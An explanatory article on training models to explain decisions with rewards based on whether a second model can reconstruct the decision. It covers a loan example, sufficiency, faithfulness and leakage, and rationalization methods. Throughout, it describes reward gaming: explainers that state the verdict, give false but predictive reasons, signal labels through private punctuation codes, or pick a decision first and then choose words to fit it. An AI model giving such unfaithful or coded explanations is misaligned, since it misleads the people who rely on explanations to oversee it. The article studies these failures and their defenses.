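# Rewarding explanations by whether a second model can reconstruct the decision from them

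## How the reward works and what its terms mean

A reconstruction reward is a signal for training an AI model to explain its decisions. The model makes a decision and writes an explanation, and a second model tries to recover the decision from the explanation. The first model gets more reward the more often the second succeeds. Researchers have trained systems on versions of this reward since 2016. The early systems labeled a text and picked out words from it to explain the label. By 2026 the method had spread to language models that explain themselves in sentences, and to models that describe another network's internal activity in words.

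The model takes an input x and returns a decision ŷ, such as a label, an answer or a ruling. The explainer, often the same model, produces an explanation e. The simulator, q, then assigns a probability to each possible decision. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the model's actual decision, written log q(ŷ|e) if the simulator receives only the explanation and log q(ŷ|x,e) if it also receives the input. The reward is zero when that probability is 1, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Some systems use a coarser reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. In the basic form, the simulator has to predict what the model decided, even if that decision was wrong. For example, if the model wrongly turns down a loan, a good explanation lets the simulator predict the refusal.

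This reward is attractive because nobody has to label explanations. Training on explanations written by people teaches a model what people would have said, which may have little to do with how the model works. People can't just mark which explanations are accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The model's decisions, however, are easy to record. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, take their supervision from observed behavior for this reason. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, call their method scalable because the explanations and behavior both come from the model, with no case labeled by hand.

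A model is also a far cheaper reader than a person. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues checked their automatic simulator by doing its task themselves, and needed 1,800 responses to cover less than 1% of their data. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used a small commercial language model as the simulator and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about seven dollars.

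### A loan example

In this invented example, a bank's model denies any application in which debt exceeds 45% of income. It denies a loan to an applicant whose debt is 62% of income. The applicant lives in district 9, a fact the model does not use. The simulator sees the file and, before reading any explanation, gives "deny" a probability of 0.60. The table shows how five explanations affect that probability, with the reward in natural logarithms.

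| Explanation | Probability of "deny" | Reward | Gain over no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The application is denied" | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.501 |
| B. "Debt is 62% of income, above the 45% limit" | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.405 |
| C. "The file was reviewed with care" | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.000 |
| D. "The rule compares debt with 45% of income" | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.405 |
| E. "Applications from district 9 are denied" (false) | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.460 |

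The bare verdict scores highest, though the applicant learns nothing from it. The false reason comes next, ahead of both true ones, because the simulator can easily find the district in the file and predict the decision from it. B leaves some doubt, since a bank might make exceptions for people over the limit. The score does not depend on whether the model actually uses the district.

The gaps between the top four are small compared with the gap between any of them and C, and this changes what training favors over time. Many reinforcement learning methods sample a group of outputs, then make those above the group's average reward more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose one step samples each of the five explanations once. The average is −0.157, and only C falls below it, so training at first favors the true reasons along with everything else that is informative. Once the explainer stops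 writing sentences like C, the average of the other four is −0.068, and B and D fall below it. Training then begins to make true reasons rarer and the verdict and the false rule more common.

### What the terms mean

*Sufficiency* is the property that the explanation alone is enough to recover the decision. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight the passages supporting their answers, turned it into a number. They take the probability that the model gives its decision on the full text and subtract the probability it gives the same decision on the highlighted passage by itself:

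sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here m is the model's probability for the decision it made on the full input, and r is the passage. A result near zero means the passage is sufficient. This measure uses the model as its own simulator. In the loan example, A and B are sufficient but D is not, because a reader without the file cannot tell from D whether this applicant's debt is 62% or 20%.

DeYoung and colleagues pair this with an opposite measure, comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence drops when the passage is removed. A reconstruction reward has no such component. If it did, E would fail, because removing the district from the file doesn't change the denial.

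*Simulatability* is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict what the model does. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two experiments on people that later work has often reused. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must say how the input would have to change for the model to return a different output. The meaning of "counterfactual simulation" has since shifted slightly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the current usage, in which the observer sees the original input, output and explanation and predicts the model's output on an altered input.

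Doshi-Velez and Kim had human observers in mind. Hase and colleagues let the observer be a person or a model. In practice, training requires a model, because a person cannot act as the observer in a loop that runs for thousands of steps.

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the explanation and what actually produced the decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is mainly about this distinction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on a reason that played no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out. B and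 D are faithful to the loan model and E is not. A makes no claim about how the model reached its decision, so almost nothing in it could be unfaithful.

Researchers differ on how simulatability relates to faithfulness. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person. They note that earlier work usually tested faithfulness by checking whether some model could predict the outputs from the explanations. A printout of the network's weights is perfectly faithful by that standard, since running them reproduces every output, but no person could use it to predict what the network will do.

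Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights indicate a correct answer, even though every highlight misrepresents which words mattered. The loan example supports their view, since E raises the simulator's accuracy but is untrue. Successful prediction is some evidence that an explanation carries information about the decision, but weak evidence about which information the model used.

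*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a version of this failure inside trained systems, called the dominant selector. One component, the selector, decides the answer from one part of the text, then passes a different part that is likely to lead a second component to the same answer. In the paper's invented movie review, the reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector could decide on a negative rating from "Iran" and pass on "disappointed". The second component does use "disappointed", which looks like a sensible basis for a negative rating, but the selector had already chosen that rating from "Iran".

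*Leakage* occurs when an explanation gives the decision away, by stating it or encoding it, so that the simulator needs no reasons. Hase and colleagues test for it by hiding the input and asking whether the simulator can name the decision from the explanation alone. They estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% in e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. They do not conclude that these explanations are bad. Good reasons point to their conclusion, so B would probably leak by this test too.

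The usual tests for leakage and sufficiency are nearly the same. Both hide the input, show the simulator the explanation, and check whether it can recover the decision. Recovery counts as a success in the literature on sufficiency and as a warning sign in the literature on leakage. The two cases differ in whether the explanation contains reasons, which the simulator's probability does not measure.

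Leakage can also be hidden in a *private code* between the explainer and the simulator, in which words carry information other than their ordinary meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call the general phenomenon a Trojan explanation. In one of their examples, a system highlights commas for one class and periods for another, so the simulator can infer the label from highlights that look like noise to a person.

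### Why stating the verdict is optimal

The result in the loan table does not depend on the invented probabilities. Let p(ŷ|e) be the true frequency with which the decision ŷ accompanies the explanation e, across all the inputs the model meets. Adding and subtracting its logarithm splits the reward into two parts:

log q(ŷ|e) = log p(ŷ|e) − log [p(ŷ|e) / q(ŷ|e)]

Now average over inputs, decisions and explanations. The first part becomes −H(ŷ|e), where H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the decision that remains after someone has read the explanation as well as anyone could. The second becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

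E[log q(ŷ|e)] = −H(ŷ|e) − E[KL(p(·|e) ‖ q(·|e))]

The expected reward is minus the sum of the remaining uncertainty and the simulator's error. For decisions from a fixed list, neither quantity can be negative, so the expected reward can't exceed zero. It reaches zero when the explanation leaves no uncertainty about the decision and the simulator interprets it without error. An explainer that writes "denied" after every denial and "approved" after every approval meets both conditions with any competent simulator. A complete and true reason can at best match that reward, and only if the simulator always draws the right conclusion from it. It earns less whenever the simulator makes an error in inference.

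The same expression appears in information theory as a bound. *Mutual information*, I(ŷ;e), is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) sets out an inequality due to Barber and Agakov which, in the present notation, reads

I(ŷ;e) ≥ H(ŷ) + E[log q(ŷ|e)]

with equality when the simulator's probabilities match the true ones. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built a method on a bound of this form. They wanted to pick the features of an input that carry the most information about a model's output. They could not compute that information directly, so they trained a selector and a predictor to maximize E[log q] instead. To maximize the reward is therefore to maximize a lower bound on how much the explanation reveals about the decision. For an explanation in free text,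 nothing reveals more about the decision than the decision.

H(ŷ) is constant only if training doesn't change the decisions. If training can change them, the model can also earn a high reward by making its decisions predictable. For example, if a bank denies every applicant, the simulator can predict its decisions without any explanations. Hase and colleagues guard against this by optimizing only the explanations, not the predictions, to help the simulator.

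Showing the simulator the input changes the picture. The expected reward is now −H(ŷ|x,e) minus the simulator's error, and if ŷ is a deterministic function of x, as it is for the loan rule, the entropy is zero before anyone writes a word. A simulator with unlimited power, one that could represent the model's own function exactly, would predict every decision from the file. No explanation could help it. All of the 0.511 that the simulator loses on the unexplained loan is its own error, and B is worth 0.405 because it removes most of that error. (A language model that samples its answers at random is not deterministic in this sense. There an explanation written after the answer can inform even a perfect simulator, but the only news it brings is which answer came up.)

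So when the simulator sees the input, the value of an explanation exists only relative to a limited reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the mathematics for this. They fix a family V of predictors that an observer can use and define the entropy of ŷ given x for that observer as the lowest average loss any member of the family achieves:

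H_V(ŷ|x) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](ŷ)]

If V contains every possible function, this equals the ordinary Shannon entropy. For smaller families it can be larger, and processing the data can then create information, which is impossible in ordinary information theory. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. A real reader, however, cannot use the message until it is decrypted. Similarly, an explanation of a deterministic decision adds nothing that was not already implicit in the input and the model, but it may still allow the simulator to work out the answer.

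The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the simulator. The sentence about the 45% limit scores 0.405 with a simulator that has never seen this bank's decisions. It scores zero with one that has learned the rule from a thousand past files, and perhaps also with one too weak to compare two percentages.

### Where the systems differ

What an explanation has to contain depends largely on whether the simulator sees the input. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) hide the input from the simulator. Their explainer selects a few words from a document, and a simple linear model, which they call the layperson, must recover the classifier's decision ŷ from those words alone. The loss for a message m is −log p(ŷ|m). The message therefore has to contain the facts of the case, so D would lose most of its value while B would keep its value.

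If the simulator sees the input, the explanation can be short and general, as D is, but the simulator may do the task itself and ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured this effect in text classification. They balanced the test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Language models that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. Adding explanations of how the classifier handled other examples raised the scores only slightly for three of the four simulators. The gains were clearest on the hardest dataset, where the classes were emotions as close as anger and annoyance.

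The simulator may have to recover the decision being explained or another decision by the same model. In the first case, the explanation may already contain the answer, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues observe. In the second, the simulator might have to predict the model's decision for the same applicant with debt at 40% of income. The model would approve. B and D lead to that answer, E leads to the wrong one, and A doesn't help. This is why Hase and Potts reward reasoning for predicting answers to changed inputs. However, how well this prevents an explanation from earning reward by just containing the answer depends on which changes the designer picks. If the applicant's debt is changed to 70% instead, the verdict stays the same and A looks informative again.

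Leakage can also occur through the examples the simulator learns from. In the *ConSim* protocol, the simulator studies explained examples and then predicts new cases without explanations, so that nothing gives the label away. The protocol can also replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop the simulator from solving the task by itself. In the 2026 study, Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon". Under the anonymous labels, it beat every real concept-based method they tested, because it told the simulator which profession "Class_0" stood for.

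The simulator can either stay frozen or learn together with the explainer. A frozen language model interprets words roughly in their ordinary sense, which limits private codes, though the explainer can still learn to exploit its fixed mistakes and biases. A simulator that trains alongside the explainer learns from it what the words mean. In the loan example, the pair could come to use "reviewed with care" for denials and "reviewed with attention" for approvals, and C would move from the bottom of the table to the top.

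In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that this problem occurs in practice. They trained the method from *Learning to Explain* on images of handwritten digits and let the selector reveal only one pixel per image. The predictor still identified the digit with 96% accuracy. Since one pixel's value contains almost no information about the digit, the selector had classified the image itself and signaled the class through the position of the pixel it chose. They also proved that when the label is a deterministic function of the input and there are at least as many features as classes, joint training with a penalty on the number of selected features is optimized by selecting at most one feature per input.

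Treviso and Martins had anticipated the danger and took three precautions. They barred very common words from the messages. They gradually hid the classifier's decision from the explainer during training, until it saw the decision only 20% of the time. They also kept the layperson simple, because they thought a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.

Finally, a designer can subtract a baseline from the simulator's score. The obvious choice is the simulator's score without the explanation, log q(ŷ|x), and subtracting it gives the last column of the loan table. That column is useful for evaluation because it shows that C contributed nothing and does not credit the explainer for decisions that were easy to predict from the input alone. But the baseline is the same for every explanation of a given file and decision, so subtracting it does not change the order of the five,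 and the verdict still ranks first. Hase and Potts use a related comparison, in which the simulator sees the model's original answer but not its reasoning. Only a term that varies with the explanation can change the ranking for a single decision, so Hase and colleagues penalize explanations that let the simulator recover the decision without the input.

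## Selecting words from the input so that a predictor can recover the label

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the system that most later work on this reward starts from. One neural network, the selector, acts as the explainer by picking a few words from a text. Another, the predictor, acts as the simulator and has to predict the text's label from those words alone. The two networks train together, without annotations showing which words to pick.

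The target in this game is the label that came with the text, such as a reviewer's rating, and the predictor's output is the system's decision. In the later game by Treviso and Martins, the target is instead the decision of an already trained classifier.

### The original game

Lei and colleagues worked mainly with beer reviews from a website where people rate appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. The selector gives each word a probability, and a random draw then sets z_t to 1 if word t goes to the predictor and to 0 if it doesn't. With ratings y scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the cost of a selection is

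cost = (prediction − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

The squared error is small when the selected words are enough to predict the label. The λ₁ term penalizes each selected word, and the λ₂ term penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, which favors phrases over scattered words. Because a draw of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, training samples a few selections from each review and makes those with lower total loss more likely.

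Ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, so a selector could pick words about taste to predict a smell rating. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues cut the 1.5 million reviews to between 80,000 and 90,000 per aspect, keeping those in which the aspect ratings agreed least. They then tested the selections on 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. The selector chose 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. Sentences about the right aspect contained 96% of the words chosen for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. The figures were 81%, 88% and 65% for words picked by attention, the weights a network places on parts of its input.

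That is a good result for a system trained without any marked sentences, but the measure depends only on where the selected words are. A comma in a sentence about smell counts as correct, just as "excellent" does.

When the labels are classes, training usually minimizes the log loss −log q(y|e), where e is the selection. As before, this maximizes the mutual information I(y;e) if the predictor is the best possible, here because the dataset fixes H(y). (With ratings and squared error, training minimizes the remaining variance of the rating instead of its remaining entropy.) Because e depends on the selector, it can inform the predictor through what the words mean or through the fact that the selector picked these words and not others. High mutual information therefore may not indicate a good explanation, even though it looks like a reasonable definition of one.

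### How a comma can stand for a rating

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* that this game can produce the punctuation code described earlier, here with a comma selected from every negative review and a period from every positive one. Nearly all reviews contain both marks, so neither is evidence about the beer.

Such a code can develop gradually. The selector reads the whole review, so it can learn to work out the rating. Suppose that early in training it happens to pick commas slightly more often from negative reviews. The predictor can then lower its loss by giving "negative" a higher probability whenever it sees a comma. Selecting a comma from the next negative review then produces a lower loss, so the selector does this more often, and the predictor relies on commas more. By the end, the explanation is only a punctuation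 mark, but the predictor is as accurate as the selector's hidden classification.

The penalties on length and continuity make this worse. One of Lei and colleagues' example selections, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", has a penalty of 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, for six words, one switch into the selection and one out of it. A comma selected as a code from the middle of a review has a penalty of λ₁ + 2λ₂, which is 5λ₁ lower. If the selector classifies well, the code also has the lower prediction error.

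Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this collapse "degeneration" and looked for it in the original system. They used only the sentences about appearance, with two classes instead of ratings, and penalized selections of more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The selector tended to pick color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these texts begin with the beer's color, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector had split the colors into positive and negative groups. The predictor reached 76.4% accuracy on development data, compared with 82.3% for a model that read everything. This evidence is only suggestive because some colors may be associated with better ratings.

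Another of their experiments is more convincing. They had a separate classifier read the full text, and gave its predicted label to the selector as an extra input. (Treviso and Martins did nearly the opposite when they hid the decision from their explainer for most of training.) The predictor then reached 87.0% accuracy from about eight words, compared with 87.1% for a model given the full text. They also trained a fresh predictor on the words the selector had left behind, and it reached 85.8%, compared with only 83.1% when they removed words at random instead. The selector had therefore removed less of the ordinary evidence than random removal would, even though the predictor could recover the label from its selections almost as well as a model could from the full text.

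A code is especially easy to form with two classes because it needs only two symbols. Yu and colleagues found that 90.1% of the words the original system selected came from the right sentences when it predicted ratings, compared with 86.1% when it predicted one of two classes. They attribute the difference to the finer feedback that ratings provide.

### Predicting from the words left over

The repair that Yu and colleagues propose is an adversary, the complement predictor, which tries to recover the label from the unselected words. If L is the predictor's loss and L_c the complement predictor's loss, the selector pays an additional penalty of

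max(L − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty disappears only when the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by at least the margin h, so training encourages comprehensiveness. If the selector picks only a comma, the complement predictor gets all the descriptions of the beer and does well, so the selector is penalized.

The selector that receives the label did much better with the adversary. Accuracy at predicting the label from the unselected words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the predictor's own accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. On full reviews covering several aspects, the share of selected words in the right sentences rose from 68% to 86%. Yu and colleagues also showed two people the reviews with the selected words blanked out. The readers guessed the label correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the original system's unselected words, and more often said they had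 too little information.

Accuracy on the leftover words is 73.6%, still far above the roughly 50% expected if the selection contained all the evidence. The adversary can also lead the selector to keep words that only happen to correlate with the label. In one example, the task was to name the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about working for a software company. The selector kept "working" and "loans" as well as the two nouns.

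A code can survive in principle too. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimizes their objective if it is sufficient, comprehensive and compact. A selector could meet all three conditions by taking all the important words and adding a comma to the negative selections and a period to the positive ones, provided the length limit leaves room for the extra mark. The predictor could then use only the punctuation, because the adversary ensures that the important words are selected but not that the predictor uses them.

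### Making two selectors compete

Chang and colleagues try to prevent the code in a different way. For the negative class, for example, they train one selector on negative reviews and another on positive reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives a selection and predicts which kind of review it came from. Both selectors are rewarded when the discriminator classifies their selections as coming from a negative review. The positive class uses the same arrangement with the labels swapped.

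If the selector for negative reviews picks commas, the other selector can pick commas from positive reviews, and the discriminator cannot tell the selections apart. To stay recognizable, the first selector has to pick words that the other cannot find as often. Suppose that "watery" occurs in 20% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. The other selector can pick it in at most 5% of its reviews, so it cannot match the first selector if that one picks the word more often. Chang and colleagues show formally that the other selector's best strategy is to pick each word as often as the first does, or as often as the word occurs in its own texts if that is lower.

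The proof treats a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently of one another once the class is known, and it assumes that the selector picks each word independently. Real reviews don't satisfy either assumption. In tests on beer and hotel reviews, the method matched human markings best on five of six aspects. On the sixth, the smell of beer, it scored 40.1 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, against 57.3 for the original game.

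The method also selects evidence for each class, whether or not the system would choose that class. For a beer with a positive appearance rating, it selected "really light body like water" as evidence for a negative rating. This phrase might persuade someone that the rating was negative, but it comes from the reviewer's comments on mouthfeel and is no reason to dislike the beer's appearance.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

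Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning a code in which the choice of what to show signals the label. They hide each part of the input with probability one half, regardless of what the input contains, and train a predictor to recover the label from whatever remains. Because this choice contains no information about the label, the predictor has to learn what the visible parts themselves indicate. Their EVAL-X is a predictor of this kind that scores other systems' selections, and their REAL-X uses one as the simulator while it trains a selector.

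Testing the finished selections by training a new predictor on them does not expose a code, because the new predictor can learn the code too.

The table gives results on images of handwritten digits. L2X is the method from *Learning to Explain*, again limited to one pixel per image. INVASE is another method that trains the selector and predictor together. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimization procedure but trains its two networks together.

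| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. The control matters most here because BASE-X and REAL-X differ in how their predictors are trained, and their scores under EVAL-X differ by 30 points. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank selections from 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29.

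Random subsets also help when a selector omits a fact that matters only because it determines which other facts are relevant. In Jethani and colleagues' medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of dying. A selector trained jointly with the predictor can show it the scan for one group of patients and the X-ray for the other. The predictor can then infer the blood result from which one it receives, so the explanation leaves out the blood test even though the decision depends on it. On three artificial datasets with this structure, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which others were relevant, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

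REAL-X still lets the selector read the whole input and infer the label before choosing words. Take a review that praises a beer's smell and complains that it tastes flat. The selector can infer the overall rating from the full review, then select "tastes flat" if the rating is negative or the praise if it is positive. The predictor gets the right answer by reading the selected phrase in its ordinary sense, so no private code is needed. But the selector has still made the decision and chosen words to fit it, which is the dominant selector problem again.

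### Selecting without leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the problem in a way that covers both the comma and the well-chosen phrase. Let S be the selected parts of the input and x_S their values. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

Learning that the selector made the choice must not change the probability of any label. Feature leakage is defined in the same way, with the unselected values in place of the label. In one example, there are two independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

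| Bits | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First bit is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second bit is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second bit is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A predictor that knows this scheme is always right, although the selector hides 62.5% of the bits. Knowing only that the first bit is 1 would leave the sum equally likely to be 1 or 2.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the selected values. If two inputs agree on everything in S, the selector must be equally likely to choose S for both. The comma scheme fails this condition because changing the rest of a review from hostile to friendly would change the selection while the comma stayed the same. A sensible human reader who highlights "tastes flat" as the strongest complaint also fails it, because they have compared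 the phrase with the rest of the review, and anyone who sees the highlight can infer that the review contains nothing worse.

Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), satisfies the condition by construction. It begins with the whole input hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals more, based only on what it has already revealed, and it can't hide anything again. A value that stays hidden until the end therefore never influenced the selection.

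To test the other methods, they used ten binary features and calculated the highest accuracy a selector could reach without leakage for each number of features it reveals. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, though the label depended on all ten. SUWR stayed within the limit. It also beat REAL-X on held-out images of digits and clothing, perhaps because leakage gives a system more ways to overfit.

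To keep this guarantee, SUWR has to make its first choice before seeing any of the input, with the same probabilities for every input. If all combinations of values are possible and the selector may reveal only one feature, the choice can't depend on the input. This is tolerable for images of centered digits, where some regions are usually informative. It is a much bigger problem for reviews, because the seventeenth word could be "delicious" in one and "the" in the next. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on numerical data and small images, so their experiments don't show how well it would select words.

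### When both networks settle on the wrong words

A selector and predictor can also fail without sharing a code. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe a text with two sentences, the first more informative about the label. The selector happens to start by picking the second, and the predictor learns to interpret only that one. If the selector then picks the first sentence, the predictor handles it badly and the loss rises, so training pushes the selector back to the second.

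They illustrate this with invented losses. When both networks use the better sentence, the loss is 1, and when both use the worse one, it is 2. Switching only the selector away from the worse sentence raises the loss from 2 to 10, and switching only the predictor raises it to 20. The loss therefore falls only if both networks switch together.

The shape of the objective causes this. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a linear function of the selector's probabilities. Because the predictor adapts to the selector, the selector's loss is effectively the minimum of these linear functions, which is concave. A concave function has its low points at the corners, where the selector always picks the same sentence, and a corner where that sentence is a poor choice can still be a local minimum.

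To produce the effect deliberately, they first trained the predictor only on the opening sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance, and then started the normal game with smell as the target. After 20 rounds of this pretraining, the system picked the first sentence in 80.5% of test reviews, even though that sentence contained the relevant words in only 0.5% of them. Its accuracy was still 76.8%, because ratings for different aspects are correlated. In another test, they put a punctuation mark that agreed with the label 80% of the time in front of the first sentence, and the system picked that sentence in 99.9% of reviews.

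Their remedy, A2R, adds a predictor that sees every sentence, each weighted by the selector's probability for it, so it keeps learning something about sentences the selector rarely picks. The selector trains on the added predictor's loss, and an extra term keeps that predictor's answers close to those of the ordinary predictor, the only one used after training. A2R cut the 99.9% to 29.8%. But in the worst case, where the target was palate, the system still chose the first sentence 97% of the time after 20 rounds of preparation. A2R also has no specific defense against codes, since the weights could signal the label.

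A better search may fix interlocking, because an interlocked pair has a higher loss than it could reach. It is also more likely to find a code, because a code has a very low loss. Some jointly trained systems may therefore seem sound only because their training stopped short of the optimum. Jethani and colleagues give incomplete optimization as one reason why INVASE sometimes selected the directing feature when in theory it shouldn't.

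### Correlations that the selector creates

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a selector can make a meaningless pattern predictive of the label even when the data is clean. Let T be a pattern that is independent of the label in the data, so that P(y|T) = P(y). The predictor receives T only when the selector g picks it, and P(y|T,g) can differ from P(y). For example, suppose that every review contains a period, half the reviews are positive, and the selector picks the period from 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. Then 60% of the periods that reach the predictor come from positive reviews, and training can strengthen this correlation.

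In one experiment, they trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words with no reward for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these essentially random selections predicted beer smell with about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts was only about 58% accurate on the same selections, so the words contained little ordinary evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so much of its 95% may be memorization of the training set. The experiment shows how readily a predictor can learn to fit labels to arbitrary selections, but not that the selector had developed a stable code.

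Liu and colleagues' repair adds an attacker that searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select periods from negative reviews. The predictor is then trained to give even odds on whatever the attacker selects. The attacker succeeded very often in the original game and around 50% of the time with the repair. A successful attack does not always expose a code, because a negative review may contain real praise. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor still treats real praise as positive after this training, as long as the praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The predictor's target for the praise is then a weighted average of 1 and 0.5, with at least half the weight on 1, so its confidence that the review is positive stays at 0.75 or more.

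The attacker improved the match with human markings over the original game in all nine comparisons on beer reviews. The largest gain was for appearance with 10% of the words selected, where F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. But these scores measure plausibility, so a selector that decides the label first and then passes on the phrases a person would have marked would get a perfect score.

### What the guarantee covers

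The 2021 paper on interlocking calls the main attraction of word selection "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. Highlighting methods that score words after the fact cannot provide this guarantee. Word selection provides it for the predictor, which never receives the unselected words, but not for the system as a whole. In the comma scheme, the word "watery" determines the prediction by making the selector choose a comma, even though "watery" counts as excluded. Only a selector like SUWR, which never uses the words it leaves out, extends the guarantee to the whole system. Even then, nothing ensures that the predictor uses the selected words in the sense a reader would give them.

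In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) give up the guarantee that only the selected words influence the decision. They train a single model to classify the full text and to score how much each word supports each class. The scores are trained so that the model can still recognize the class from the high-scoring words but not from the rest. The model does not learn to classify from these partial texts, so it has no opportunity to learn a code from them. On movie reviews, removing the highest-scoring words lowered the model's confidence in the correct class by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.21 for the original two-network game, and classification was also more accurate. The highlighted words can no longer dictate the decision, but any other word in the review may have influenced it.

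## Training written explanations against a simulator with a penalty for leakage

Unlike a selector, which can only pass on words already in the text, an explainer that writes its own sentences can add what the text leaves out, such as the general rule behind a decision. But it can also just write down the verdict. The idea of rewarding sentences through a second model dates from 2016. In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried to stop explainers from leaking the verdict by subtracting a penalty for leakage from the reward.

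### Describing birds so that a classifier can name them

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to complete sentences such as "This is a Kentucky warbler because ..." from a photograph and the name of the species. The network learned partly by reproducing descriptions that people had written. It also learned from a second network, which received the generated words without the photograph and predicted which of 200 species they described. The reward was the probability that this second network gave to the true species. The target was therefore the correct label rather than the system's own decision, as in the original word-selection game.

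As in word selection, the choice of words has no useful gradient, so Hendricks and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard method that samples a sentence and raises its probability in proportion to its reward.

The second network had learned from the human descriptions and stayed frozen. It named the right species for only 22% of human descriptions it had not seen, partly because people had not written them to tell species apart. For example, "This is a white bird with grey wings" fits many birds. After the describing network was trained with the reward, the second network named the right species for 59.13% of its sentences, compared with 22.32% for sentences from a network trained only to describe photographs. Hendricks and colleagues considered this comparison unfair because the reward trains for this outcome, so they also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank five systems' sentences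 for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78. Without the reward it ranked 2.97, slightly behind a system that wrote one fixed description per species without using the photograph (2.92).

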